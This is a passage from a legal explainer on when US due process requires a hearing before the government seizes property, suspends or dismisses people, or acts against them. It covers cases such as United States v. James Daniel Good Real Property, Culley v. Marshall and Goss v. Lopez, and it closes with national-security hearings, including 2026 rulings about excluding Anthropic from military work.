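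The charges were dropped on 1 September, and Scalia wrote that the risk of a mistake had then risen substantially. Yet Homar had no hearing until the 18th. Even then the university did not tell him that the police had reported a confession, so he could not respond to it. He saw the report only after the university had decided to demote him to groundskeeper. The university's president then heard him and upheld the demotion. The Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether the hearing had come too late, and the Third Circuit in turn remanded the case in *Homar v. Gilbert* (1998).

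The four men's losses differed in length and in how far they could be undone:

| Person | Loss | Time | What could be undone | Grounds beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudermill | Dismissal | Nine months from appeal to written decision | Nothing, since the commission upheld it | The board's own reading of his file |
| Donnelly | Dismissal | About 11 months until the order to take him back | He regained the job but not the pay | The board's own view of an eye test |
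| Mallen | Suspension | Up to 90 days from his request to a decision | The suspension would have ended on acquittal | A grand jury's indictment |
| Homar | Unpaid suspension | About four weeks, followed by demotion | He eventually received full back pay | Arrest and a felony charge |

In *Fuentes*, the Court required a hearing before a person lost a stove for even three days. In *Homar*, the shortness of the loss helped to justify having no prior hearing, but it was not the only justification. If a neighbour had only telephoned the university to say that Homar was buying marijuana, no outside body would have tested the accusation and no public charge would have damaged confidence in the police. Scalia did not say in his opinion whether the university could then have stopped Homar's pay before hearing him. The university could have sent him home on full pay and asked him about the call the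 next morning.

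## Why did the government have to warn a drug offender before seizing his house?

The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* that the federal government should have given James Daniel Good a hearing before it seized his house, even though he had pleaded guilty to a drug charge. By contrast, an indictment was enough to suspend a banker without a prior hearing in *Mallen*, and an arrest was enough to suspend a policeman in *Homar*.

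### Four and a half years after the search

On 31 January 1985 Hawaii police searched Good's home and found about 89 pounds of marijuana, along with seeds, hashish oil and drug equipment. About six months later he pleaded guilty in state court to promoting a harmful drug. He was sentenced to a year in jail, five years' probation and a $1,000 fine, and he forfeited $3,187 in cash that the police had found.

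On 8 August 1989 the federal government sued to take the house and the four acres around it. It used civil forfeiture, in which the government claims to own property because of its connection with a crime. The suit is against the property itself, which is why the case has an odd name, and it can succeed even if nobody is convicted. In 1984 Congress had extended drug forfeiture to any land used "in any manner or part" to commit or help commit a serious drug offence.

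Ten days later a magistrate judge, acting ex parte, found probable cause to believe that the property was forfeitable. The government's affidavit described the 1985 search and Good's conviction. Officials seized the property on 21 August without telling Good first. He was renting the house to tenants for $900 a month. The government let them stay, but they had to sign an occupancy agreement and pay their rent to the US Marshal.

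Nobody explained the long wait. According to the Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, the government's lawyer, Edwin Kneedler, said the record did not show the reason. The government had refused to tell Good when its agents first learned of the drugs. One justice called this "kind of a weak excuse". Kneedler then suggested that federal prosecutors had acted promptly once they heard about the case.

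Good argued that the government had sued too late and that the seizure violated due process. The justices unanimously rejected the first argument because the government had sued within the five years the law allowed. It could therefore keep trying to take the house. They accepted the second argument by 5 votes to 4.

### A warrant was not enough

Kneedler's main argument was that the government had a warrant. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and allows warrants only on probable cause. He argued that when the government seizes property to enforce the law, complying with that amendment is all the process the Constitution requires. He relied on *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), in which the Court had let states jail a suspect before trial once a judge found probable cause, without a hearing at which the suspect could argue back. Kneedler said that if this process was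 enough to detain a person, it must also be enough to seize his land.

A justice asked Kneedler about a law that let the government seize up to a million dollars from anyone it had probable cause to suspect of a crime, to cover the fine if that person was convicted. Kneedler thought a warrant would probably make this constitutional, but the justice disagreed.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, replied that the same seizure can violate two amendments, so a court has to check both. The government seized Good's house because it claimed to own it, and it immediately took over the right to manage it, whereas police who take a bloodstained coat want it as evidence. The Court had judged similar seizures under the due process clauses in *Fuentes*, *Mitchell*, and an earlier forfeiture case about a yacht. Kennedy said *Gerstein* was different because an arrest begins a criminal case,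 which has many other safeguards.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, found it "paradoxical" that the government could lock up a suspect on one-sided evidence but could not take over his rental property. The comparison is awkward for the majority, since most people would rather lose their rent than go to jail. But police usually can't warn a suspect before arresting him because he may run, and there was no such risk with Good's house.

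### Control of the house

Kennedy then applied the Mathews test, starting with what Good had lost. The seizure took away his right to sell the property, live in it, use it as he liked and collect the rent. The government could evict the tenants or alter the buildings. Good kept only a right to ask for the property back at "some unscheduled future hearing". Kneedler had pointed out that Good could easily have asked for an early hearing after the seizure but never did.

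In *Doehr*, the Court required a prior hearing even though the owner kept the use of his home. Good's loss was plainly greater. The government answered that in practice he had lost only $900 a month in rent. Kennedy thought that loss was significant in itself, because the rent was much of what the house could earn him.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, thought the majority gave too much weight to the property being a home. Good did not live there, and the people who did had been allowed to stay. In her view, courts give homes special respect to protect privacy, a Fourth Amendment concern that the warrant had already addressed. She saw Good's remaining loss as financial, and the Court had already said that customs officers could seize cash without a prior hearing.

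She was right that this was a weak case for invoking the shelter of the home. Kennedy invoked it anyway, but he also said that the rule covers real property in general, so it cannot depend on whether anyone lives there. The owner's loss of control explains the rule better. A landlord who can no longer choose his tenants, sell the building or decide on repairs has lost most of what ownership consists of, even if the building is a warehouse.

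### The innocent owner

The forfeiture statute exempted owners who did not know about the drug offence or had not consented to it. But to issue a warrant, the magistrate judge only had to find probable cause that someone had used the property for a drug felony. The government did not have to give him any evidence about what the owner knew.

The Los Angeles Times' *High Court Curbs Drug Case Forfeitures* reports that in the week before the decision, a Seattle businessman nearly had his restaurant shut down because prosecutors had evidence that his brother had sold drugs there. An affidavit could describe the brother's sales accurately and still omit whether the owner knew about them, which was the one fact that mattered to him. He was the best person to ask, but under the old procedure nobody asked him until after the seizure.

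He would get a hearing eventually, but the federal courts had heavy backlogs of civil cases, and Kennedy expected that an owner might wait many months for one. If the owner won then, he would get the restaurant back but would still have lost the months in which he could not run it.

O'Connor and Justice Clarence Thomas objected that none of this applied to Good, because he was not an innocent owner. O'Connor added that a prior hearing would have been pointless for him, since the government needed to show only probable cause and already had his conviction. Thomas thought the conviction had given Good notice.

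Kennedy replied that "fair procedures are not confined to the innocent". This follows from the usual rule that courts measure the risk of error across cases generally, though O'Connor had some reason to complain that Good had challenged only the seizure of his own property. Thomas's point about notice is harder to accept, because being fined $1,000 by a state court in 1985 did not give Good notice that the federal government would seize his house in 1989.

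Good could also have raised two arguments that his conviction had not settled. One was that the suit was too late, as he later argued. The other was that losing a house and four acres was an excessive punishment, a defence that the Court recognised in another case while his own was pending.

Good's conviction was certainly better evidence than the indictment in *Mallen*. But that indictment was itself part of the danger to the bank, while Good's conviction was four years old and gave the government no reason to hurry.

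### The budget target

Kennedy wrote that a neutral hearing was particularly important because the government stood to make money from the seizure. He quoted a 1990 memo in which the Attorney General urged federal prosecutors to bring in more forfeitures. The Justice Department was falling short of the $470 million it had projected for the year, and the Attorney General wrote that "every effort must be made to increase forfeiture income" in the remaining three months. According to the Los Angeles Times, federal agents had seized more than $2 billion in property in the seven years before the decision.

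The memo shows why a court should be careful about relying on officials' word, though it came a year after they seized Good's house and so doesn't show that they took it for the money. An official with a budget to fill may sincerely believe that an owner must have known about the drugs, and he has little incentive to look for evidence that she didn't. The magistrate judge had no stake in the outcome, but he heard only from people who had one.

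Officials who keep what they seize fall somewhere between the self-interested sellers in *Fuentes* and the inspectors who seize bad food. They may have excellent reasons for pursuing a drug dealer, but they also gain from a mistaken seizure if nobody proves the mistake.

### The yacht

The government's best precedent was the Supreme Court's *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974). In March 1971 a company leased a yacht to two residents of Puerto Rico. The authorities found marijuana on board in May 1972 and seized the yacht on 11 July, without warning the company or the lessees. They notified the lessees afterwards, but the lessees did nothing, and the government kept the yacht, worth $19,800, for official use. The company had known nothing about the drugs, and discovered that it no longer owned the yacht when it tried to repossess it over unpaid rent.

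Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, upheld the seizure for the Court. Even Stewart, the author of *Fuentes*, agreed that there was no need for a prior hearing. Brennan gave three reasons:

- The seizure served important public purposes. It brought the yacht under the court's authority, stopped people from using it for more crimes and helped enforce the criminal law.
- A warning might have defeated those purposes, because someone could move, hide or destroy a yacht.
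- Public officials had decided to seize it, whereas self-interested private parties had started the seizures in *Fuentes*.

Douglas dissented. He asked how there could have been a special need for speed when the police had waited more than two months after finding the drugs, which as far as he knew consisted of one marijuana cigarette.

Warning the lessees before seizing the yacht would have given them a chance to sail it away, and that risk was as great in July as in May. The two-month delay does suggest that the yacht was doing little harm in the meantime, and officials who wait that long will find it hard to claim an emergency.

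The government had let more than four years pass before seizing Good's house, so there was no emergency. A warning would have done no harm, because he could not move his four acres of land in Hawaii.

Rehnquist and O'Connor pointed out that the ability to move the yacht was only one of Brennan's three reasons. The other two seemed to apply equally to Good, since the government was fighting drug crime and its own officials had decided on the seizure. The 1990 memo is only a partial answer to the point about officials, because Puerto Rico had also gained from its seizure by keeping the yacht for its own use. The real difference between the cases is that an owner could frustrate the court by moving a yacht but not a house.

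### What the government could have done instead

The government argued that it had to seize the house before a court could hear the forfeiture suit. This old rule came from cases about ships, which might leave for another port before the court decided who owned them. Kennedy replied that the court only needed the property within its reach, and that for land, an official could do this by posting a notice on it and leaving the court papers with the occupant. The principle still matters for property abroad. Law360's *Split 9th Circ. Curbs Foreign Asset Forfeiture Without Control* reports a ruling, based partly on due process, that a court must have at least constructive control (legal power over a thing without physically holding it) before it can hear a forfeiture case against a foreign defendant's property.

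Everyone agreed that the public had an interest in taking property from drug dealers. Kennedy then asked what the government gained by taking it before the hearing, which was a narrower question than the government wanted. The government had three legitimate concerns at that stage, and he thought it could deal with each while leaving Good in control of the house.

The government could have kept Good from selling the house by recording a *lis pendens*, which warns buyers of the lawsuit. If there was evidence that he might destroy the house, a judge could have ordered him not to, without hearing him first if necessary. To prevent more drug crimes there, the police could have gotten ordinary search and arrest warrants. Kennedy added that the government's own policy was to leave occupants in place until the case ended, so it could not have been very worried about damage.

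Rehnquist still worried about damage, because an owner who expected to lose the several dwellings on the property might burn them down out of spite. O'Connor disliked making important federal interests depend on the details of state law, which governs the *lis pendens*. These risks are real, and the majority still allowed the government to seize land first if it shows that a *lis pendens*, a restraining order or a bond would not be enough.

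Suppose a neighbour had seen Good carrying cans of petrol into the house the day after he learned of the lawsuit. The government could have gone to a judge that afternoon and got an order forbidding him to damage the property. The judge would have issued the order before hearing from Good, but it would only have stopped him from doing something he had little legitimate reason to do. If he had already ignored such an order, or had told the neighbour that he would, the government would have had a good argument for seizing the house immediately.

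The last part of the government's interest was avoiding the burden of a prior hearing. Kennedy thought this burden would be small, because an owner was already entitled to a hearing before he lost the property for good, and the government could hold that hearing first and seize the house afterwards. O'Connor expected a heavier burden. She wrote that few owners contested forfeitures and that the ruling would give more of them a reason and an opportunity to do so.

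She was probably right that more owners would fight while they still had the property. That would be a drawback if the owners who had not fought before lacked a defence, but not if they had given up despite having one. Stewart and Albert had disagreed about the same question in *Goldberg*, and the justices had no better evidence this time.

Kennedy said little about the rent the government might lose. If Good kept the house for another year before losing it, he would collect $10,800 that arguably should have gone to the government. A judge might have dealt with this by ordering the tenants to pay their rent into court, much as White had suggested for Fuentes's instalments.

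### The distillery

The dissenters' strongest argument was historical. In *Dobbins's Distillery v. United States* (1878), the Court had upheld the forfeiture of a distillery and its land after a tenant broke the liquor tax laws. A judge issued a warrant on a prosecutor's affidavit, a marshal seized the property, and the hearing came later. O'Connor said the government had done almost exactly this to Good. Other nineteenth-century cases had allowed officials to seize land for unpaid taxes without a prior hearing. Rehnquist argued that the Mathews test was designed for modern welfare and disability programmes, which had no history to consult, and that judges should not use it to overturn a practice this old.

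Kennedy left the old cases standing but explained them as emergencies, because the government could not survive without prompt payment of taxes. In 1902 it still got nearly three quarters of its revenue, $479 million out of $653 million, from taxes on liquor, tobacco and imports. By the 1920s Congress had given income taxpayers notice and a chance to be heard before the government took their property, unless delay would put the money at risk. Since tax collectors could usually wait for a hearing, Kennedy saw no reason why drug agents couldn't.

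Thomas doubted that the government had needed money more urgently in the 1870s than in the 1990s. He also found it strange that the majority treated the government's interest in revenue as a justification for seizure in one century and an objection to it in another. Kennedy's explanation does look as if he devised it afterwards to fit the cases, and he called it only their "apparent rationale". But the dissenters' history was narrower than they suggested. It mostly concerned taxes, and the oldest forfeiture practice concerned ships and customs. None of it involved a statute that let the government take a house and four acres because someone had committed a drug offence there.

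Thomas himself was troubled by that breadth. He thought the statute might go so far beyond its historical models that the Court would one day have to reconsider forfeiture. But he did not want to start with this case, because the owner was a convicted drug offender who had been living somewhere else.

### Congress adopts the rule

Lawyers on both sides told the Los Angeles Times that the government could still take most of a real drug dealer's property, as long as it held the hearing first. A police captain in Orange County, California, said "We mostly seize cash, not property" and expected no effect, because dealers there mostly rented.

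O'Connor had written that if forfeiture was too harsh, Congress should fix it. Seven years later Congress did, at least for real estate, when section 7 of the *Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000* added section 985 to title 18 of the U.S. Code. The government now starts a case by filing a complaint, posting a notice on the property and serving the owner. It normally can't seize the property, evict anyone or interfere with their use of it until a court orders the forfeiture. In the meantime, it can record a *lis pendens*, a public notice that the property is the subject of a lawsuit, and enter to inspect the property and make an inventory.

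If the government wants the land sooner, it has to tell the court. The judge must then either hold a hearing for the owner or find, without hearing from the owner, both probable cause and exigent circumstances. Congress copied the definition of those circumstances almost word for word from Kennedy's opinion. An owner whose land is seized without a prior hearing gets a prompt one afterwards.

Probable cause and exigency are separate requirements. A videotape of drug sales in the kitchen gives a prosecutor an excellent case for forfeiture, but it does not show that the owner will sell or wreck the house next week. The section does not cover money from the sale of land, which an owner can hide as easily as any other money.

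### Two borrowed cars

The difference between land and movable property mattered again in the Supreme Court case *Culley v. Marshall* (2024). Halima Culley had bought a car for her son at college in Alabama. In February 2019 the police stopped him, found marijuana and a loaded handgun, and took the car. The same week, police elsewhere in the state took Lena Sutton's car after finding methamphetamine in it while a friend was driving. Alabama began forfeiture proceedings against both cars within two weeks. Both women got their cars back because they were innocent owners, Sutton after about 15 months and Culley after 20.

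Both women wanted a hearing soon after the police took their cars, to decide whether the state could keep them while the forfeiture case went on. Neither argued that the police should have warned her first. The Court ruled against them 6–3. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that due process requires only a timely forfeiture hearing. To decide whether a hearing is timely, courts look at how long the delay was, the reason for it, whether the owner asked for a quicker hearing and whether the delay harmed the owner's case. Culley had waited six months to answer the state's complaint and another year to argue that she was innocent. Kavanaugh distinguished *Good* because an owner can move or hide a car but not land.

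That explains why the police could take the cars without warning. It is a weaker reason for keeping them so long, since an owner could hide a car or lend it out again only if a judge gave it back. Alabama already addressed that risk by letting owners recover a car if they posted a bond for double its value, but a bond that size is little help to someone who needs the car to get to work.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the government's financial stake had been crucial in *Good* and was just as important here. In 32 states and the federal system, money from forfeited property goes into law enforcement budgets. She described claims that Wayne County, Michigan, kept cars unless their owners paid $900, rising to $2,700 for a third seizure. An owner who needs her car may pay even if she has a good defence, much as Sniadach might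 have settled to get her wages released. The majority did not deny that such abuses happen, but said that the Constitution does not require this remedy and that states are free to provide it.

### Gorsuch's doubts

Culley and Sutton had relied on the Mathews test. Kavanaugh answered that the Court had not used it in two earlier cases about seized cash and cars, and that it probably would not have helped Culley and Sutton. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Thomas, went further in a separate opinion, arguing that the test is for benefits such as welfare and Social Security. He thought judges should not give special weight to the government's interests when it wants to take someone's private property.

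In his view, due process originally meant that the government had to win a jury trial before it took anyone's property. It could seize property before a trial only where long practice allowed it, as with pirate ships, smuggled goods and unpaid taxes. He doubted that this history could justify modern forfeiture, which mostly dates from the 1970s and 1980s and brought the federal government $2.5 billion in 2018.

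Rehnquist had also preferred history to the Mathews test, and he used it to argue for the government. Gorsuch's reading of the history would probably have helped Good. Under that reading, *Dobbins's Distillery* would not justify seizing a house over marijuana, because it was a tax case. An owner of land or goods might therefore be better off without the test, because the government could no longer argue that a hearing was too expensive or too slow. But she could lose if officials were following an old practice, even if the seizure was unnecessary.

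Bloomberg Law's *High Court Forfeiture Case Has Seed for Due Process Test's Demise* (2024) suggests that the opinion could lead to a fundamental change in constitutional law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Issues Flawed Ruling in Asset Forfeiture Case* describes it as showing a possible majority for curbing forfeiture. Gorsuch, Thomas and the three dissenters were all worried about how the police use these laws, but they did not form a majority against the Mathews test. Sotomayor wanted lower courts to remain free to apply it, and she noted that the six appeals courts that had used it in forfeiture cases had split three to three on whether to require an early hearing.

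## What do these cases share that the act-first cases lack?

The government had to hear Good before it took his land, but it could take a yacht first and hear the owner later, because a yacht, unlike land, can be moved before a hearing. That difference explains the forfeiture cases, but it does not obviously explain why a guard should be heard before he loses his job, or a welfare recipient before her payments stop. A rule for all five decisions would have to rest on something they share that is absent from the cases in which the Court allowed summary action.

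| Decision | Hardship while waiting | Who gained from speed | Urgency | Fact in dispute | Lesser measures available | Cost of an early hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg* | No money for food or rent | The city's budget | None, apart from saving money | Often whose account to believe | None that kept a family fed, only quicker hearings | High: staff time and payments the city could not recover |
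| *Fuentes* | No stove or stereo | The seller | None shown | Whether the seller's poor repairs excused the buyer | Paying instalments into court | Low, since many buyers would not ask for one |
| *Doehr* | Trouble selling or borrowing | The man suing him | None alleged | Who was to blame for a fight | A short order against selling the house | Low by the Court's account, higher if every owner had to be heard |
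| *Loudermill* | No pay | The employer | None | Whether he lied, and whether that justified dismissal | Suspension with pay | Very low: a letter or a conversation |
| *Good* | No control of the house and no rent | The government, which kept what it seized | None after four and a half years | For many owners, whether they knew about the drugs | A notice in the land records or a restraining order | Low, since the owner would get a hearing anyway |

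### Features that only some of the five share

The person must stand to lose something that matters, but the loss need not cause severe hardship. Brennan called hardship the "crucial factor" in *Goldberg*, but the Court never asked whether Loudermill was destitute, and Doehr went on living in his house. Eldridge's family did become desperate, and the Court still refused him the oral hearing that welfare recipients had won. Stewart wrote in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fuentes* opinion that some form of notice and hearing must come before any loss that is more than trivial. A company that loses a warehouse full of stock easily meets that standard.

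The two debt and damages cases suggest another rule, that the state must hold a hearing first when it lends its power to a private party. Stewart thought the danger of a mistaken seizure was "especially great" there. But the Court also required a hearing first in cases where the government was acting for public purposes. Good lost his house to a programme against drug crime, New York was protecting public money, and the Cleveland board was removing a guard it thought dishonest. A broader rule for anyone with a financial stake would cover the prosecutors, who had a budget target, and perhaps the city. It would not cover the school board, which would make no money from dismissing a man whose work it found satisfactory. The private-party rule would also have required a hearing first in *Mitchell*, where the Court let a private seller have a refrigerator seized before the buyer was heard.

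The cases also differ in the kind of fact in dispute. A judge could not tell from DiGiovanni's affidavit who had started the fight, and a welfare official could not tell from a file whether a landlady was right. But nobody disputed Loudermill's conviction or Good's, and Fuentes had formally agreed that she was in default. Stewart accepted that simple issues might justify a less formal or quicker hearing, but he thought they could not remove the right to be heard. He quoted a 1915 rule that when an owner complains of losing property without due process, "it is no answer" that the owner had no good defence.

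Having a lesser measure available comes closer to being a shared feature. An employer can suspend a guard with pay, and a court can forbid the sale of a house for a few days or collect a buyer's instalments until it decides who keeps the stove. *Goldberg* is the exception, because New York wanted to stop paying welfare and no milder measure would have done that while leaving the family with money for rent. Brennan could suggest only that the city hold its hearings faster. A lesser measure seems to matter mainly because it makes waiting for a hearing safe, as paid suspension does.

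The cost of an early hearing varies the most across these cases. In *Loudermill*, the government had to pay for a letter and a few days' wages. In *Goldberg*, it had to pay for something close to a trial for anyone who asked, and for benefits that ineligible people would never repay. White noted in the Supreme Court's *Loudermill* opinion that *Goldberg* was the only case in which the Court had required a full adversarial hearing before an agency acted. The Court required both the cheapest and the most expensive of the five hearings, so low cost cannot be what the decisions have in common.

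### Poultry, vitamins and mines

In three decisions, the Supreme Court let the government act before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had gone bad and demanded them for destruction. When the warehouse company refused, the city stopped goods from entering or leaving. The Court held that officials could destroy unfit food before a hearing, and that the company could sue for damages later if the food had been sound.

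In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), federal officials started 11 seizures of a food supplement because they believed a booklet sold with it misled buyers. They did not have to show the product was dangerous. The Court allowed the seizures before any hearing, reasoning that even a harmless product can injure the public if people buy it as a cure.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) upheld a law that required federal inspectors to stop surface mining at once if a violation put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent harm to the environment. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. A stop order lapsed after 30 days unless the government had held a hearing.

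The companies in the act-first cases also had a lot to lose, since burned poultry can't be restored and a closed mine earns nothing. The officials could also be wrong. Whether a booklet is misleading is at least as debatable as whether Fuentes had defaulted, and the Court conceded in *Hodel* that mistakes occur in every regulatory programme, including those for emergencies. Both groups of cases therefore involve heavy losses and a real risk of error.

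Unlike the act-first cases, none of these cases involved a special need for speed. That is one of Stewart's three conditions in *Fuentes*, along with an important public interest and an official's decision under a narrow statute. *Fuentes* met none of the three, and *Doehr* lacked at least the public interest and the need for speed. The government can make a decent argument that *Goldberg*, *Loudermill* and *Good* met the other two conditions, because officials made those decisions to protect public funds, the honesty of school staff and the enforcement of the drug laws, although the forfeiture statute in *Good* was hardly narrow.

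The US Supreme Court also centred *Good* on whether there was a "pressing need for prompt action". Kennedy explained the old seizures of bad food as cases of "executive urgency".

### When waiting does no harm

The absence of danger from a short delay is the only feature in the table that all five cases share. Delay can be dangerous because people get hurt in the meantime, as they might from bad poultry, or because the owner may put the property out of reach, as the yacht's lessees could have done. Stewart's list of permitted seizures covered both kinds of danger, and in a footnote he added an attachment that a state court had needed to have any power over the case.

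In these cases, it was safe to wait long enough to hold a hearing, and waiting added no more than the usual expense of holding one. That ordinary expense can't count as a danger. If it did, *Goldberg* would be a counterexample, because New York permanently lost money every time it paid someone who did not qualify. White's point about the stove raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since Firestone's security lost a little value each time Fuentes used it. A delay of a week or two would have cost Firestone very little, though a delay until trial might have cost it much more.

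*Cold Storage* is an awkward case for this account because it is the leading example of urgency, but its facts were not very urgent. The company argued that there was no emergency because the poultry would stay in the same condition for three months in cold storage. The city could have left it there under guard and held a hearing. The Court replied that it was largely up to the legislature to decide whether a hearing should come before the destruction of bad food.

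Later justices have cited the food decision as if the case were urgent. One defense of that reading is that the ordinance covers a whole class of cases. Most bad food is on its way to a shop or a kitchen, so a city can reasonably have one rule for all of it, much as Powell judged the disability procedure by the typical worker. Florida's law, by contrast, let a seller seize goods from any buyer because a few might hide them, and Stewart rejected it for that reason. The two decisions are consistent if a law may presume danger only where danger is usual. Even so, a modern court would probably ask why the city could not have sealed the warehouse door.

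The government does not always have to hold a hearing first, even when waiting is safe. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, 424 U.S. 319 (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court refused Eldridge the oral hearing he wanted before his benefits stopped, though nobody would have come to harm if the agency had paid him for a few more months. Part of the reason is that a worker who later won received all the benefits he had missed, as *Mathews* notes in explaining the government's argument, although this did not save Eldridge's house.

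But if a prior hearing means a fair opportunity to respond, Eldridge had one when he exchanged letters with the agency, and *Mathews* limits only how elaborate the hearing must be. On this reading, when the government can safely wait, it must let a person respond in some way before it acts, and the three factors determine what further procedure it owes.

*Homar* is harder to explain away, because the university stopped a policeman's pay before hearing from him. The Court relied there on the criminal charges and the shortness of the loss, and in *Mitchell* on documents, a bond and a quick hearing afterwards. Both decisions fit a strong presumption in favor of a prior hearing, which the government can overcome if it has something reliable in place of the missing response and can end the loss soon. They don't fit a rule that the government must always hold a hearing first when it can safely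 wait. By contrast, the school board had only its own reading of Loudermill's file, and he had lost his job permanently.

### A minister's licence

*Bell v. Burson* (1971) resembles a safety case because it was about a driver's licence. Paul Bell was a clergyman who drove between three rural communities in Georgia. A five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000. Bell had no insurance, so Georgia law required the state to suspend his licence unless he posted security for the claim or settled it. The state offered him a hearing before the suspension, but he could not argue there that the accident was not his fault.

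The Court held that this was not good enough. Georgia's law was meant to ensure that injured people could collect their money, and a driver who was not at fault would owe them nothing. The state therefore first had to determine whether there was a reasonable possibility of a judgment against him. Fourteen years later, White relied on *Bell* when he wrote that an employer needs reasonable grounds for a charge before dismissing someone.

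Georgia gave Bell an early hearing and still lost, because the hearing left out the one question on which he might have won. The state's purpose mattered more in this case than the kind of property. Georgia had no evidence that Bell was a dangerous driver, and a week's delay would only have postponed his posting of security.

The Court went the other way in *Dixon v. Love* (1977), where Illinois revoked a truck driver's licence because of his record of traffic offences. It allowed the state to revoke the licence first and hear him later. Love needed to drive for a living, as Bell did, but a man with Love's record might well hurt someone while he waited for a hearing. He also had much less to dispute, because courts had already convicted him of the offences.

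### The pupil who can be sent out at once

*Goss v. Lopez* (1975) puts both answers into a single rule. Ohio law let a school principal suspend a pupil for up to 10 days without a hearing. Dwight Lopez was one of about 75 pupils suspended from his Columbus school after a lunchroom disturbance, and he said he had only been standing nearby. The Court ruled 5–4 that the school should have told him what it accused him of and, if he denied it, explained its evidence and let him give his side.

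This can take a few minutes in the corridor. The principal doesn't have to let the pupil bring a lawyer or cross-examine anyone. White thought even this would be "a meaningful hedge against erroneous action", because a principal who hears that the facts are in dispute may speak to the teacher or another pupil before sending anyone home.

The Court made an exception for a pupil whose presence endangers people or property or threatens to disrupt teaching. The school can remove him at once, and the hearing "should follow as soon as practicable", according to the opinion as quoted in *Procedural Due Process* (1976), a law review note on the case. Suppose a teacher reports on Tuesday that a boy broke a window on Monday. The principal can ask him about it before suspending him. If the boy is throwing chairs on Tuesday, the principal can remove him from the building and ask him about the window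 on Wednesday. In both cases, the boy could lose the same 10 days of school, and the principal is equally likely to be wrong about who broke the window.

The exception covers disruption as well as danger. That is probably sensible for a school, where one pupil can stop thirty others from learning, but a principal could stretch "disruption" to cover anyone who argues. The safeguard is that the removal lasts only until a very short conversation can take place. The Court limited *Goss* to short suspensions, but *Procedural Due Process* predicted that it would broadly affect administrative law. That prediction proved correct in *Loudermill*, where White took much of his minimum for public employees from *Goss*.

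### Fitting the hearing to the time

*Goss* also shows that whether there is time for a hearing depends on how elaborate the hearing is. Officials nearly always have time for a conversation, even when they have no time for witnesses. Henry Friendly worked out this idea in the same year. In *Judge Henry Friendly and the Mirror of Constitutional Law*, Boudin (2007) ranks him among the most distinguished federal appeals judges the country has had.

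Friendly (1975), in *Some Kind of Hearing*, listed the parts of a hearing in rough order of importance. An unbiased decision-maker came first, then notice of the proposed action and its grounds, then a chance to give reasons against it. The rights to call witnesses, to cross-examine and to have a lawyer ranked lower. He thought a person should get more of these parts as the stakes rise and as each part becomes more useful, and fewer as the burden on the government grows. The three factors Powell set out a year later closely resemble these considerations. In *Loudermill*, White cited Friendly when he called the chance to give reasons, either in person or in writing, a fundamental requirement.

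Officials who say there was no time for a hearing have usually considered only the longest kind. Suppose inspectors learn on Monday that a warehouse will ship jars of sauce on Friday with labels that leave out peanuts. They couldn't hold a trial by then, but they could send the company their laboratory result on Monday afternoon and read its reply on Wednesday. The company might show that they had tested the wrong batch. If the lorries are already loading, there may be time only for a telephone call, and if the jars are in the shops, the inspectors should act first.

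This flexibility makes future decisions hard to predict. Black complained in his dissent in the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg* decision that "nothing" in the majority's balancing "indicates what tomorrow's balance will be". Someone deciding today whether to seize a warehouse would want a clearer rule than a balancing test that courts will apply later. Stewart's three conditions in *Fuentes* offered one, but two years later *Mitchell* made them much less firm.

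Mashaw argued in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the Court's three-factor test concentrated on technique and neglected values, and that the Court should have considered the different theories of value that the due process clause reflects. The Court's own opinions give this objection some support. Stewart wrote in *Fuentes* that a hearing serves "abstract fair play" as well as accuracy, and Kennedy repeated the passage in *Good*. The second *Mathews* factor concerns only mistakes. If a welfare department were right 99 times in 100, the test would give little reason to let anyone speak, though many people would still feel wronged if the government took their income without listening to them.

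*Adaptable Due Process* (Parkin 2012) makes the best case for balancing. A safeguard that worked when a court adopted it may stop working as circumstances change. Parkin points out that welfare agencies have begun to cut people off on the basis of automated decisions that are hard to challenge, and that funding cuts have left few recipients with any prospect of a lawyer at their hearings. Balancing lets courts respond by requiring better safeguards, instead of holding them to a list fixed in 1970 that no longer works. The Court has long said that due process does not have "a fixed content unrelated to time, place and circumstances".

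That is a good answer to anyone who wants a permanent list of procedures, but only a partial answer to Mashaw, because a court can reweigh the factors every year and still leave out the value of being heard. It also doesn't help Black's official much, since a balance that adapts is harder to predict. But he can still predict the result fairly well by working out what would happen during the few days a short exchange of letters takes. If he can name a specific harm that no milder step would prevent, the cases give him a good argument for acting first. If he can name only expense or a general wish to be firm, he should expect to lose unless an outside body has already tested the charge and the deprivation will be brief.

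## When must the government hear a company before acting on national security?

An official who wants to act before a hearing has to name a harm that would come from waiting a few days. In national security cases, the official may say that the harm can't be described in public. Judges know less about such threats than the official does, so they defer more than they would to a school board or a welfare office. But if officials could skip a hearing just by citing national security, no company with military customers could count on being heard. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, has developed a rule between these extremes. In August and September 2026, two federal courts reached opposite conclusions on whether the government should have given Anthropic a hearing before shutting it out of military work.

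### The unclassified evidence

Before the government labels an organisation a security risk, officials must tell the organisation, show it the unclassified material they plan to rely on, and let it reply, at least in writing. They may withhold classified evidence. They can act before doing this only if they show a "particularized need" for haste, meaning a reason specific to the case.

The D.C. Circuit set out this rule in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), after the State Department had listed an Iranian opposition group as a foreign terrorist organisation. The court held that the department had violated due process even though it had complied with the statute. Justice White had also written in *Loudermill* that following the procedures in a statute does not necessarily satisfy due process.

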